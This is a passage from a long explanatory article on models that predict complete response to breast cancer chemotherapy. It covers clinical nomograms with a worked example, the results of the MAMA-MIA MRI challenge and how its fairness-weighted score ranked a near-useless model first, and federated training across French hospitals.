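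Later nomograms have the same weakness. Antonini, Pannain and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Review of Nomograms Used for Predicting Pathological Complete Response*, examined seven, all built from past records, and concluded that they cannot be generalized to other settings because drug choices differ. The highest AUC, 0.94, came from a study with 130 patients, about 46 of them responders, and 11 predictors, mostly blood measurements. With so few responders, an equation can easily fit chance patterns in the data.

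### One patient, step by step

Most of these charts rest on logistic regression. The model multiplies each item in the patient's file by a fixed coefficient and adds the results to a constant. The total, Z, is the logarithm of the odds of pCR, and a standard formula converts it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-Z}}$$

Any total gives a probability between 0 and 1, which the Duke group's rules for adding up drug probabilities did not guarantee. A computer finds the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes of past patients most probable.

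A German team has published every coefficient of such a model for HER2-negative cancer (Häberle, Erber and colleagues, *Prediction of pathological complete response after neoadjuvant chemotherapy for HER2-negative breast cancer*, 2025). Three of its inputs are percentages that a pathologist estimates on the stained biopsy: the share of cancer cells with oestrogen receptors, with progesterone receptors, and with Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. The table applies the coefficients to an invented patient.

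| Item | Her value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −1.969 |
| Age | 50 | −0.0108 per year | −0.540 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 25 | 29.51 divided by BMI | +1.180 |
| Tumour stage (1 to 4) | 2 | −0.4824 per stage | −0.965 |
| Grade (1 to 3) | 3 | +0.4206 per grade | +1.262 |
| Cancer in the lymph nodes | No | −0.2430 if yes | 0 |
| Tumour type | Ductal | −0.1559 if ductal, −0.4229 if lobular | −0.156 |
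| Oestrogen receptor | 80% | −0.0137 per point | −1.096 |
| Progesterone receptor | 20% | −0.0190 per point | −0.380 |
| Ki-67 | 40% | +0.0170 per point | +0.680 |
| Total | | | −1.983 |

The model then multiplies the total by 0.9714 and subtracts 0.0190. Coefficients fitted to one group of patients tend to be too large for another, so this step, called shrinkage, pulls predictions slightly towards the average. Z is then −1.945, which gives odds of 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%.

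If the same tumour had no hormone receptors, the probability would be 37%. If 5% of its cells had oestrogen receptors and none had progesterone receptors, the probability would be 36%, although the tumour would count as receptor-positive by the usual 1% cutoff.

The printed formula has a minus sign before the BMI term, but the paper's list of coefficients has a plus. With the minus sign, this patient's chance of response would fall to 1.4%. The plus must be correct, because the minus would give nearly everyone a tiny chance in a group where 23% responded. A hospital that rebuilt the model from the printed formula would get bad predictions even though the model itself is sound, as a laboratory could have with Duke's shifted gene list. In this case, the team also offers a downloadable open-source calculator that anyone can use to check the formula.

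### How the German model fared elsewhere

Häberle and colleagues used the records of 1,166 patients who had chemotherapy before surgery at Erlangen University Hospital between 2002 and 2020. They applied the strictest definition of pCR (ypT0 ypN0), which 273 patients met. An alternative definition gave similar results.

The team mainly wanted to know how to enter the three markers into the model. Doctors usually reduce each one to positive or negative, but the cutoffs for the hormone receptors come from research on hormone therapy, not on chemotherapy. The team compared several options using threefold cross-validation, repeated 100 times.

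| How the model used the three markers | Cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|
| Not at all (age, BMI, stage, grade, nodes and tumour type only) | 0.748 |
| Positive or negative at the established cutoffs (1%, 1% and 14%) | 0.814 |
| Positive or negative at the best cutoffs for pCR (40%, 9% and 30%) | 0.828 |
| Percentages, each with a single coefficient | 0.836 |
| Percentages, each with a flexible curve | 0.832 |

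The plain percentages worked best. Cutoffs discard information, and flexible curves did not improve prediction, probably because 273 responders are too few to estimate the curves' shape reliably. The final model's AUC on its own training patients was 0.845, so it had overfitted very little.

The team then tested the finished model on a group from Hannover and on patients from two German drug trials.

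| Group | Patients | pCR rate | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover | 338 | 27% | 0.83 | Good |
| GeparSepto trial, paclitaxel | 392 | 17% | 0.77 | Too high for patients with high predictions |
| GeparSepto trial, nab-paclitaxel | 389 | 28% | 0.80 | Too low for patients with low predictions |
| GeparOcto trial, one arm | 269 | 33% | 0.75 | Satisfactory |

GeparSepto is the most informative of these tests. The trial randomly assigned patients to paclitaxel or nab-paclitaxel, the same drug bound to a protein, so the two groups differed in little except the drug. The model has no input for treatment, so it predicts the same probability of pCR for a patient on either drug. Because 17% of one group reached pCR and 28% of the other, its predictions could not fit both groups.

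To correct this, the team recalibrated the total for each treatment. For paclitaxel, the new total is 0.68 times the old one, minus 0.78. The invented patient's 12.5% then becomes 11% with paclitaxel and 20% with nab-paclitaxel. The team derived these adjustments from the trial's own patients, so testing whether they hold requires another group.

### How much subtype explains by itself

Much of the model's AUC of 0.84 comes from whether the biopsy report shows triple-negative cancer. In the Erlangen group, 192 of the 273 responders had triple-negative cancer, compared with 226 of the 893 patients with residual disease. In 53% of the possible pairs of one responder and one non-responder, only the responder had triple-negative cancer, so a rule based only on subtype would rank them correctly. It would rank 7% incorrectly. In the remaining 40%, both patients had the same subtype, so the rule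 would have to guess and would get half of them right. This gives an AUC of 0.73. Splitting the receptor-positive cancers by grade raises it to 0.77.

For the same reason, the overall AUC depends on the mix of patients. In the GeparOcto group, 72% of patients had triple-negative cancer, and the subtype rule has an AUC of only 0.65. This probably explains much of the German model's lower score in that trial.

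The German model predicts response much better in receptor-positive cancer than in triple-negative cancer. In the outside groups, its AUC was 0.79 to 0.81 for receptor-positive cancer and 0.61 to 0.68 for triple-negative cancer, which is closer to chance than to a useful test. The two receptor percentages can't help in triple-negative cancer because both are zero or nearly zero. In receptor-positive cancer they range from 1% to 100%, and part of the model's success probably comes from identifying tumours that barely qualify as positive and respond like triple-negative ones.

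A far larger American study, which included HER2-positive cancers, shows the same pattern. Zhao, Polley and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting pathologic complete response to neoadjuvant chemotherapy in breast cancer*, used 56,209 patients from a national registry and held back 30% for testing. They compared logistic regression with an ensemble of machine-learning methods. The basic data were age, stage, grade, tumour type, other illnesses and subtype. The detailed markers were the receptor percentages, two measures of HER2 and Ki-67.

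| Subtype | pCR rate | Regression, basic data | Regression, with detailed markers | Machine learning, with detailed markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 34% | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.785 |
| HR-positive, HER2-negative | 15% | 0.749 | 0.811 | 0.817 |
| HR-positive, HER2-positive | 40% | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.751 |
| HR-negative, HER2-positive | 65% | 0.558 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Triple-negative | 39% | 0.649 | 0.654 | 0.654 |

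Subtype alone would give an AUC of about 0.68 in these patients. With the basic data, the regression reached 0.739 overall but only 0.558 in HR-negative, HER2-positive cancer. When both methods used the detailed markers, machine learning added only 0.004 to the overall AUC, so the extra markers mattered much more than the algorithm. Ki-67 was missing for nearly half the patients and the researchers estimated it, so complete records might improve the predictions somewhat.

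In an external test on 584 patients at the University of Chicago, the machine-learning model's overall AUC fell from 0.785 to 0.711, but its AUC in HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer barely changed, from 0.817 to 0.810. The overall drop therefore does not reflect the model's performance in the subtype where doctors are most likely to use it.

In that subtype the decision is often whether to give chemotherapy at all. Zhao and colleagues propose a cutoff of 7%. About 43 of 100 such patients would fall below it, and one or two of those 43 would have reached pCR. They estimate a net reduction of 23 courses of chemotherapy per 100 patients, counting each missed response as heavily as 13 needless courses.

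Going without chemotherapy might still be unsafe for the 43, because the drugs can prevent recurrence even when they don't clear the cancer from the breast. Some patients with a low chance of pCR also have a high risk of recurrence. Häberle and colleagues combined their pCR prediction with a separate recurrence risk score. Among patients with a predicted chance of pCR below 10% and a high recurrence score, only 21% were alive and free of disease after ten years (range of uncertainty 10% to 42%). These patients need a better treatment, and a pCR model cannot show whether dropping chemotherapy would leave them worse off.

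### What scans, blood tests and immune cells add

A model that uses scans or slides therefore has to add accuracy to the clinical equation when tested in the same patients and within each subtype. For HER2-negative cancer, the AUC to beat is about 0.8 for hormone receptor-positive tumours and about 0.65 for triple-negative tumours.

Many studies do not compare their imaging model with one that uses only clinical and pathology data. Jing and Wang (2025), in *A two-stage dual-task learning strategy for early prediction of pathological complete response*, trained a neural network on MRI scans taken before treatment and three weeks into it, from 624 patients in the American I-SPY 2 trial. Its cross-validated AUC was 0.820 when it also received each patient's age, race, drugs and subtype. The subtype data included several gene-expression classifications as well as receptor status. The AUC was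 0.681 without the subtype data and 0.663 with images alone. The paper reports no model without images, so it is unclear how well the subtype data would predict response alone. The second scan did improve prediction, since the AUC was 0.759 with the same non-imaging data and only the first scan.

Uyar, Başkurt and colleagues (2026), in *Remnant cholesterol inflammatory index for predicting pathological complete response to neoadjuvant therapy*, added a blood marker that combines cholesterol and inflammation to a clinical baseline model, raising its AUC from 0.738 to 0.810. The full model had an AUC of 0.84 in three other Turkish hospitals, but it overestimated the chance of pCR. Patients given a 50% chance had about a 35% chance. Only 16 of the patients at these hospitals had triple-negative cancer, and for them the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.98.

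*Exploring the added value of pretherapeutic MR descriptors in predicting breast cancer* (Malhaire, Selhane and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Institut Curie in Paris, is the most direct test of MRI against a clinical baseline. It included 129 patients of all subtypes, 59 of whom reached pCR. Two radiologists who did not know the outcomes described each pretreatment scan in standard terms, such as whether a tumour's edge was smooth or spiky. The baseline model used subtype, tumour stage, Ki-67 and the density of tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, immune cells that a pathologist can count on the biopsy slide. A second model added four MRI descriptors. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and the team trained and tested them on 100 random splits of the patients.

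The MRI descriptors raised the median AUC from 0.63 to 0.66. The difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 100 splits, each with only about 39 test patients. Ranking the same 129 patients by subtype alone gives an AUC of 0.67, so neither model clearly improved on information already in the biopsy report.

The results by subtype are more interesting, but some may be due to chance. In receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer, one of 21 patients with a spiky tumour reached pCR, against six of the other 16. In triple-negative cancer, the tumour's edge made no difference, but only two of ten patients with diffuse enhancement around the main mass reached pCR, against 28 of 45 without it. No descriptor made a significant difference in HER2-positive cancer. The team ran 45 such comparisons and four were significant, where chance alone would produce about two.

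Immune-cell density was more clearly associated with response in triple-negative cancer, with a median of 40% in patients who reached pCR and 15% in those who did not (p = 0.006). Age, stage, grade and Ki-67 predict response poorly in this subtype, so an extra marker would be valuable. But immune-cell density was already part of the French baseline model, and the study did not measure how much accuracy it added.

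## Pretreatment MRI under a common test: the MAMA-MIA challenge

The Institut Curie study, with 129 patients, was too small to settle how much a pretreatment scan adds to the biopsy report. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2024) note in *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations* that most deep-learning studies of this question used fewer than 300 patients for training. The studies are also hard to compare because each team used its own patients and its own way of measuring accuracy.

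The same group, led from the University of Barcelona, then organised the MAMA-MIA challenge. They gave every team the same training scans and tested every entry on the same patients from hospitals in other countries. Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge*. Of the 21 teams from 14 countries, 20 submitted models that outline the tumour on the scan, and the best worked well. Fourteen teams submitted models that predict pCR, and only one model did significantly better than random guessing.

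### From scan to probability

In dynamic contrast-enhanced MRI, the radiographer scans the breast, injects a gadolinium-based contrast agent into a vein and repeats the scan several times over the next few minutes. Growing tumours form new, leaky blood vessels, so the agent collects in the tumour sooner than in normal tissue. The tumour usually stands out best in the first scan after the injection. A typical scan in the challenge has about 450 by 450 points in each of 110 slices, or more than 20 million brightness values per time point.

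Researchers turn these values into a probability in two main ways. In radiomics, software measures a fixed list of properties inside the outlined tumour. Granzier, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *MRI-Based Radiomics Analysis for the Pretreatment Prediction of Pathologic Complete Tumor Response*, computed 833 properties for each tumour, covering shape, brightness and texture (for example, how often neighbouring points are equally bright). They then discarded the redundant measurements and fitted a model to the few that seemed related to pCR.

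In deep learning, a neural network learns what to measure in an image. It passes small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a map of where one local pattern occurs, such as an edge. Later layers apply filters to those maps and so pick up larger patterns. The last layer multiplies the results by weights, adds them up and typically converts the total into a probability with a formula like the one in the German clinical equation. During training, a computer adjusts the filters and weights until the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes. The German equation has 11 coefficients, while the three top-ranked pCR entries had between 2.6 million and 594 million adjustable numbers, and the training set had only 440 patients with pCR.

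### Trained in the United States, tested in Europe

All 1,506 training patients came from public US collections: 980 from I-SPY 2, a trial that tests a series of new drugs, 291 from Duke University, 171 from the earlier I-SPY 1 trial and 64 from a pilot study. According to *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation*, the scans date from 1995 to 2016. Experts had already outlined the tumour for 411 patients. For the other 1,095, a neural network drafted the outline and 16 specialists, nearly all breast radiologists, corrected it.

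The 574 European patients came from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona (312), Kauno Klinikos in Lithuania (232) and the Medical University of Gdansk in Poland (30). They reached pCR about as often as the American patients but differed in other ways.

| | Training, United States | Validation and test, Europe |
|---|---|---|
| pCR rate | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Triple-negative cancer | 34% | 21% |
| Aged 70 or over | 2% | 18% |
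| Past the menopause, where known | 38% | 65% |
| Philips scanner | 9% | 36% |
| Stronger (3-tesla) magnet | 28% | 41% |

All the European Philips scans came from Kauno Klinikos, so a model that depended on the appearance of American images would have performed worst there. The challenge paper does not state which definition of pCR each hospital used, and differing definitions could explain some of the errors.

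The organisers never released the European scans. Teams sent in their programs, and the challenge's platform ran them on 58 of the patients in a validation phase, with at most one attempt a day and 15 in all. Each team could submit only once to the final test on the other 516 patients, so nobody could adjust a model after seeing its final result. The organisers also kept the patients' outcomes to themselves. The Institute of Medicine had asked for this kind of separation after the Duke affair.

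Teams could use age, menopausal status and subtype during training, but in the test their programs received only images. An earlier contest, held in 2021, was easier in two ways. According to AuntMinnie's *multiparametric mri helps predict breast cancer treatment outcomes*, its eight teams could use clinical data such as subtype, and its training and test data came from 191 women in a single trial.

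### The three top-ranked entries

The top-ranked pCR entry came from pimed-lab, a group at Stanford University. Its program cuts out a box around the tumour, rescales it so that each point represents one cubic millimetre, and standardises the brightness, because MRI brightness has no fixed unit. Two neural networks each estimate the chance of pCR, and the program combines the estimates. Because there were few patients to train on, the group used contrastive learning early in training. Each network is given two altered copies of each tumour image and trained to produce similar numerical descriptions for the copies and different ones for other tumours. This step does not use the patients' pCR results. Training then shifts gradually to the pCR labels. In the test, the networks used only the first scan after the contrast injection.

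FME, a team from the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Medicine in Germany, came second. It started from networks that other researchers had trained to classify video clips, which are stacks of frames much as an MRI scan is a stack of slices. Its networks took one scan from before the injection and two from after it, so they could use how fast the tumour brightened. The team trained five models five times each, holding back a different fifth of the patients each time, and combined all 25 results.

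AI Strollers, from the University of Amsterdam, came third with a far smaller model. The team first trained a network to outline tumours. It then fed the network's internal numerical description of each scan to XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by earlier trees. The sum of the trees' outputs gives the probability.

### Predictions close to guessing

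The organisers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Tossing a coin for each patient gives about 0.5, as does giving every patient the same answer. The organisers also included a baseline program that draws a random number for each patient. The table shows the first four places and two lower-ranked teams with relatively high AUCs. Disparity measures how unevenly a model's errors fall on different groups of women, and the score combines it with balanced accuracy.

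| Rank | Entry | AUC (95% interval) | Balanced accuracy | Disparity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pimed-lab | 0.46 (0.40–0.51) | 0.4964 | 0.1150 | 0.6907 |
| 2 | FME | 0.57 (0.52–0.63) | 0.5405 | 0.2121 | 0.6642 |
| 3 | AI Strollers | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 0.5263 | 0.2013 | 0.6625 |
| 4 | Random baseline | 0.50 (0.45–0.56) | 0.5042 | 0.2179 | 0.6431 |
| 13 | PM | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.5580 | 0.3867 | 0.5856 |
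| 14 | ViCOROB | 0.56 (0.50–0.62) | 0.5214 | 0.3894 | 0.5660 |

No team's AUC exceeded 0.572, and the average across the 14 teams was 0.51. Only PM's balanced accuracy was significantly above that of a random classifier (p = 0.014), and with 14 teams, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would get such a result by luck. Still, the AUC intervals of FME, PM and ViCOROB all lie just above 0.5, which would rarely happen to three teams by luck. The scans probably contain some information about response, but far too little to guide treatment. About 144 of the 516 test patients had pCR. FME's model identified 26% of them, or about 37, and wrongly predicted pCR in about 67 patients who did not have it. Its PPV was therefore about 36%, compared with a pCR rate of 28% among all test patients.

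The predicted probabilities of the top three entries clustered around 27%, close to the overall pCR rate. Models tend to learn to predict the average when they find little that separates the patients, because it is then the safest guess. The higher probabilities were badly calibrated. Among the patients with AI Strollers' highest predictions, the average predicted chance of pCR was 70%, but only 33% had pCR. For FME, the figures were 59% and 38%.

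The clustering also explains why the models identified so few responders. If most probabilities lie near 27%, few will pass a cutoff of 50%. A lower cutoff would identify more patients with pCR but, judging by the AUCs, would also wrongly flag almost the same share of patients without it.

### Outlining the tumour worked much better

The organisers compared each computed outline with an expert's by the Dice score, which is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The winning team, MIC from the German Cancer Research Center, scored 0.736 in the European hospitals. The organisers' baseline, a standard outlining network, scored 0.762 in cross-validation on the American patients and 0.687 in the European hospitals, so it lost some accuracy in the new hospitals but remained useful. Twelve teams beat the baseline on both accuracy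 and fairness. The largest distance between MIC's outline and the expert's averaged about 15 mm, against 37 mm for the baseline.

Small tumours were the hardest to outline. Triple-negative tumours, which are often round with clear edges, were the easiest, and the five best teams averaged 0.76 on them. Accuracy varied little with age, menopausal status or breast density.

Teams that outlined tumors well did not necessarily predict pCR well. MIC pretrained its network on 4,799 other public breast MRI scans but came tenth in the pCR ranking. Martel Lab, a Toronto group whose single model learned both tasks together, came fourth at outlining but had an AUC of 0.47 for pCR. Poor images or unskilled teams therefore can't explain the weak pCR results.

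An expert draws the tumor outline from the image, so the answer is visible in the scan. The pCR label comes from an operation months later, after treatment with drugs that the scan doesn't show. Outlining also provides far more training labels, one for every point in the image, compared with one per patient for pCR.

### How a model that found 1% of responders came first

Half of the ranking score measured fairness. The organisers wanted models that work equally well for different women, so they compared performance across five age groups, between women before and after the menopause, and across four levels of breast density, from mostly fat to extremely dense tissue. They left subtype out of the score because it has a real biological effect on response. They also left out ethnicity, although the training data include it for nearly all patients.

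For age, they took the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest sensitivity and added the corresponding gap in false-positive rates. They did the same for menopausal status and density. The average of the three sums is the disparity, which enters the score as follows:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{balanced accuracy} + 0.5 \times (1 - \text{disparity})$$

For pimed-lab, this gives 0.5 × 0.4964 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1150) = 0.2482 + 0.4425 = 0.6907. Its model identified 1% of the patients with pCR (one or two of about 144) and 98% of those with residual disease. Its balanced accuracy was slightly below chance, so it ranked first because of its low disparity.

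A model that predicts residual disease for almost every patient looks fair because its sensitivity and false-positive rate are near zero in both young and old women, so the gaps between groups are small. A model that gave every patient the same answer would have had a disparity of zero and scored 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, more than any team achieved. The organisers had foreseen this and disqualified constant predictions, but their rule did not cover nearly constant ones.

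PM was the only team to do significantly better than chance, but it finished nine places below the random baseline. If the organisers had ranked the entries by balanced accuracy alone, PM would have come first, and the actual winner would have come eleventh of 15, one place below the baseline.

Much of the measured disparity was probably noise. The baseline made random predictions regardless of the patient, yet its disparity was 0.2179, nearly twice the winner's. Some groups were small. Only about 45 test patients were under 40, and perhaps a dozen of them had pCR, so a model's sensitivity in that group could vary widely by chance. This variation affects models that predict pCR for a fair number of patients, but not those that almost never predict it.

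One team's reported results show how unstable such figures are. *Large Kernel MedNeXt for Breast Tumor Segmentation and Self-Normalizing Network for pCR* (Musah, 2025) describes a model based on 40 radiomic measurements. In the validation phase, its balanced accuracy was 57% overall, 75% in women aged 51 to 60 and 30% in women over 70. But the validation set had only 58 patients, about ten of them over 70. In the final test, the team's balanced accuracy was 47%.

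Garrucho and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can favour fair but useless models. They suggest that future challenges assess fairness only for models that pass a minimum accuracy, or give fairness more weight as accuracy rises. If the minimum had been an accuracy significantly above chance, PM would have been the only pCR entry to qualify. They also warn that a team can narrow the performance gap between groups by making its model worse for the group in which it works best.

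### Why other studies report more

Several studies have reported much higher accuracy from pretreatment MRI. Some measure how uneven a tumour looks inside, as in *MRI-based Quantification of Intratumoral Heterogeneity for Predicting Treatment Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy* (2023). A team at Chongqing University Cancer Hospital used such a measure in a nomogram with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast MRI Quantification of Intra-Tumoral Heterogeneity May Help Predict Response to Neoadjuvant*. The nomogram also includes clinical and pathology variables, as AuntMinnie's *MRI-based nomogram predicts breast cancer treatment response* explains. Those variables may account for most of its accuracy, since the German clinical model did about as well in outside patients without using any scan.

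Granzier and colleagues found only one earlier radiomics study that had tested its model on patients from other hospitals. That study reported AUCs of 0.71 to 0.80 using contrast scans and two other kinds of MRI, one of which measures how freely water moves through the tissue. The challenge used only contrast scans, so its results don't rule out that other types of MRI are more informative.

Their own study covered 320 tumours from two Dutch hospitals, Maastricht and Zuyderland, which used five scanners between them. They built one model from MRI measurements, one from clinical data (age, stage, grade, tumour type and subtype) and one from both. They trained the models in one hospital and tested them in the other, then swapped the hospitals. They also pooled the tumours from both hospitals and held back 30% for testing. The table gives the AUCs in the test patients.

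| Model | Trained in Maastricht, tested in Zuyderland | Trained in Zuyderland, tested in Maastricht | Both hospitals mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI measurements | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Clinical data | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The Maastricht MRI model had an AUC of 0.78 on held-back tumours from its own hospital. The team had built 100 versions on different random splits of the data and kept the one that performed best on its held-back tumours, so luck probably raised the score. Without testing at other hospitals, the study could have reported 0.78 as its result. The three MRI models also had no measurement in common, whereas all three clinical models used stage, grade and subtype.

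*Deep learning-based radiomics does not improve residual cancer burden prediction post-chemotherapy* (Janse, Janssen and colleagues, 2025), another Dutch study, found a similar result. Features from neural networks gave AUCs of 0.68 to 0.74 for pCR in 41 patients from other hospitals, no better than tumour volume and subtype. The challenge paper cites the study in support of its findings on pretreatment scans, but Janse's team also had scans from the end of chemotherapy, which should have made prediction easier.

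### Little signal, or too little information

The simplest explanation for the challenge result is that a scan taken before treatment contains little information about how a tumor will respond to the drugs. The mixed test in the Dutch study supports this, because the MRI model had an AUC of 0.50 even though its training data included scans from both hospitals. Jing and Wang also got weak results from images alone, even with a second scan during treatment. Other studies have reported better results from repeated scans, such as the AUC of 0.863 in outside patients in *Longitudinal MRI‐Driven Multi‐Modality Approach for Predicting Pathological Complete Response*. Garrucho and colleagues conclude that pretreatment contrast MRI may not be enough by itself, but they do not regard their result as the best it can achieve.

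The challenge may also have been harder than clinical practice, where a doctor knows the subtype and the planned drugs. Subtype alone gives an AUC of about 0.7 in mixed groups, so a rule based on it, without any scan, would probably have beaten every entry. The drugs also affect response, as GeparSepto showed with two forms of paclitaxel. Knowing the subtype could also change how a model should use the image, because in the Paris study a spiky edge did not mean the same thing in every subtype. Dammu, Ren and Duong (2023), in *Deep learning prediction of pathological complete response, residual cancer burden*, used repeated scans from 155 I-SPY 1 patients and found that images combined with subtype and demographic data predicted better than either alone.

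The missing data explain the low overall accuracy better than they explain the scans' small contribution. Adding pretreatment scans to clinical data in the Dutch and Paris studies changed the AUC by between −0.08 and +0.03. Some of the withheld information was also partly visible in the scans, because triple-negative tumours tend to be round with a bright rim. The teams had subtype labels for nearly all the training patients, so they could have trained their networks to recognise such tumours. Any team that did so still had an AUC of no more than 0.57.

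Differences between scanners may have hidden a real signal, since they change a tumour's texture on MRI much more than its outline. Granzier and colleagues cite an experiment with a phantom, an artificial object scanned repeatedly, in which only 31 of 944 radiomic measurements were highly consistent across machines and settings. They suspect that this problem, rather than a lack of information, spoiled their own MRI models. The challenge's pCR results cover only European patients, so they cannot settle whether scanner differences hid a signal. The organisers could test this by running the same programs on American patients held back from training. To measure the effect of the missing clinical data, they could repeat the European test with subtype and regimen supplied, and compare each entry with a clinical equation that uses the same data without the scan.

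## Training and testing across hospitals: the French triple-negative study

The MAMA-MIA teams had 1,506 patients to train on because American hospitals and trial groups had already made the scans public. Most hospitals can't release patient records, so developers often have data from only one hospital. Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own records.

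In January 2023, Jean Ogier du Terrail of the French company Owkin and his colleagues published a federated model in *Nature Medicine* that predicts pCR in triple-negative cancer from biopsy slides. According to Owkin (2023), it was the first model trained on slides from several hospitals without moving the slides. Federated work on pCR has advanced little since. The September 2026 review *Beyond pCR Prediction* found no study in which federated training had led to clinical use. The US National Cancer Institute is building a federated network of cancer centres. NCI's *Federated Learning* lists chemotherapy response among the proposed models, but the network will start with a model of breast cancer risk.

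### The hospitals and the slide model

About 15% of breast cancers are triple-negative, or some 9,000 new cases a year in France, spread over many hospitals. The median published study of the subtype had 119 patients, according to Owkin's *Breakthrough in medical research published in Nature Medicine* (2023). Only one earlier study had used machine learning to predict response from whole-slide images in this subtype, using 122 slides from a single hospital and no external validation.

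A consortium with a €10 million budget, funded by France's public investment bank, assembled slides and clinical data from about 650 patients at four hospitals: Institut Curie and Gustave Roussy in the Paris area, IUCT Oncopole in Toulouse and Centre Léon Bérard in Lyon. Only two of the hospitals took part in the federated training. An earlier conference abstract by the team, *Collaborative federated learning behind hospitals' firewalls for predicting histological complete response* (2022), describes 420 patients at Institut Curie and 99 at Centre Léon Bérard. That leaves about 130 patients at the other two hospitals, presumably used for testing.

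A whole-slide image can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once. The software in the 2022 abstract therefore cuts the tissue into small tiles, and a network already trained on other data turns each tile into a list of numbers. The software averages these lists into one per patient, and a second network converts the result into a probability of pCR. The second network learns from a single label per patient, so nobody has to mark the cancer cells by hand.

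### A round of training

Federated training runs in rounds, as Ankolekar, Boie and colleagues (2024) describe in *Advancing breast, lung and prostate cancer research with federated learning*.

1. A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains that model on its own patients, which changes the model's weights.
3. Each hospital sends the changed weights, or the size of the changes, back to the server. The slides and records stay where they are.
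4. The server combines the weights into one shared model and sends it out for the next round.

The rounds continue until the shared model is accurate enough. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, eight German university hospitals trained a model on heart scans in 20 rounds, with ten passes through each hospital's data per round.

Servers usually average the weights in proportion to each hospital's number of patients. For two hospitals with $n_1$ and $n_2$ patients, the new value of any weight is

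$$w = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.80 in Lyon (99 patients) and to 0.60 in Paris (420 patients). The shared value becomes (99 × 0.80 + 420 × 0.60) / 519, or 0.64. Lyon has little influence on the result because it has only 19% of the patients. If its slides look different from those in Paris, the shared model may fit Paris well and Lyon badly. Researchers call this problem client drift, where each participating hospital is a client.

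Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) probably saw an example of this in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, when they trained a model to outline tissue types on bowel cancer slides at three German hospitals. Dice scores were 0.82 and 0.75 at the two sites with slides from Cologne, and 0.69 at the site with slides from Munich.

### What collaboration added

For the 2022 abstract, the French team trained the second network on one hospital's patients alone and then on both hospitals' patients by federated learning. They also built a clinical model from the tumour's grade and the percentage of tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes. They concluded that the federated model was better than the single-hospital models and the clinical model. They used cross-validation, so the test patients came from the same two hospitals as the training patients.

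In 2023, Owkin made the more modest claim that the predictions "match the performance of methods based on structured clinical data". Its announcements give no AUC. Babendererde and colleagues write in their survey of earlier work that the French federated model outperformed all the local ones. Collaboration therefore seems fairly certain to have helped, but it is doubtful that the model predicts better than an ordinary pathology report.

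The features the network learned may explain why. It learned to rely partly on tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes and on apocrine tumour cells, which resemble sweat gland cells, without being shown examples of either. Pathologists can already count the lymphocytes, which were the clearest sign of response in triple-negative cancer in the Institut Curie MRI study. A network that mostly relearns this count could save pathologists time but would add little accuracy.

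Federated training for other tasks has tended to help small or weak hospitals most. In *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation*, researchers treated the four American MRI collections from MAMA-MIA as separate hospitals and trained a network to outline tumours. Compared with training on one collection alone, the Dice score rose by 1.3% for I-SPY 2 (980 patients) and by 23.4% for the pilot study (64 patients). *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) covers a different clinical prediction at 25 centres. The average AUC was 0.845 when each centre trained alone and 0.872 with federated training, the same as with pooled data. Results improved at 24 of the centres.

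Collaboration doesn't always help. In *FedMann*, a study of the blood cancer myeloma at two sites, the federated model had an AUC of 0.69 on one site's test patients, compared with 0.70 for that site's own model. Ankolekar and colleagues found that federated models beat "centralised" ones in 15 of 25 cancer studies, but some of those comparisons were with models trained at a single hospital, so the count doesn't show that federated training is better than pooling the data. There is also no obvious reason why it should be. Only two of the 25 studies predicted response to treatment.

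### What federated learning does not protect against

Patient information can leak through a model's weights even if the records never leave the hospital. The German clinical equation is simple enough to show how. Training it on one patient changes the constant by an amount proportional to the prediction error, which is her outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. Each coefficient changes by the same amount multiplied by her value for that item. If she is 50, the age coefficient changes 50 times as much as the constant, so anyone who sees both changes can divide one by the other to get her age. They could work out her tumour stage and receptor percentages in the same way.

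With hundreds of patients and many training steps, the contributions mix and are much harder to separate. Hospitals can also encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum. This does little when only two hospitals train together, as in France, because each can subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's. Hospitals can also add random noise to the updates, a method called differential privacy, but using it strictly makes models less accurate, according to *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology*. Only five of the 25 studies in the review by Ankolekar and colleagues named any such privacy method.

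Federated learning also makes wrong labels harder to find, because only the hospital that holds the original records can check the outcomes against them, as William Barry did at Duke. Owkin's software keeps a traceable record of every operation, which would show who trained which model and when, but not whether a patient recorded as a complete response had one. The partners can still run a partial check by testing each hospital's own model on the other hospitals' patients. An AUC far below 0.5 would suggest that someone had reversed the labels.

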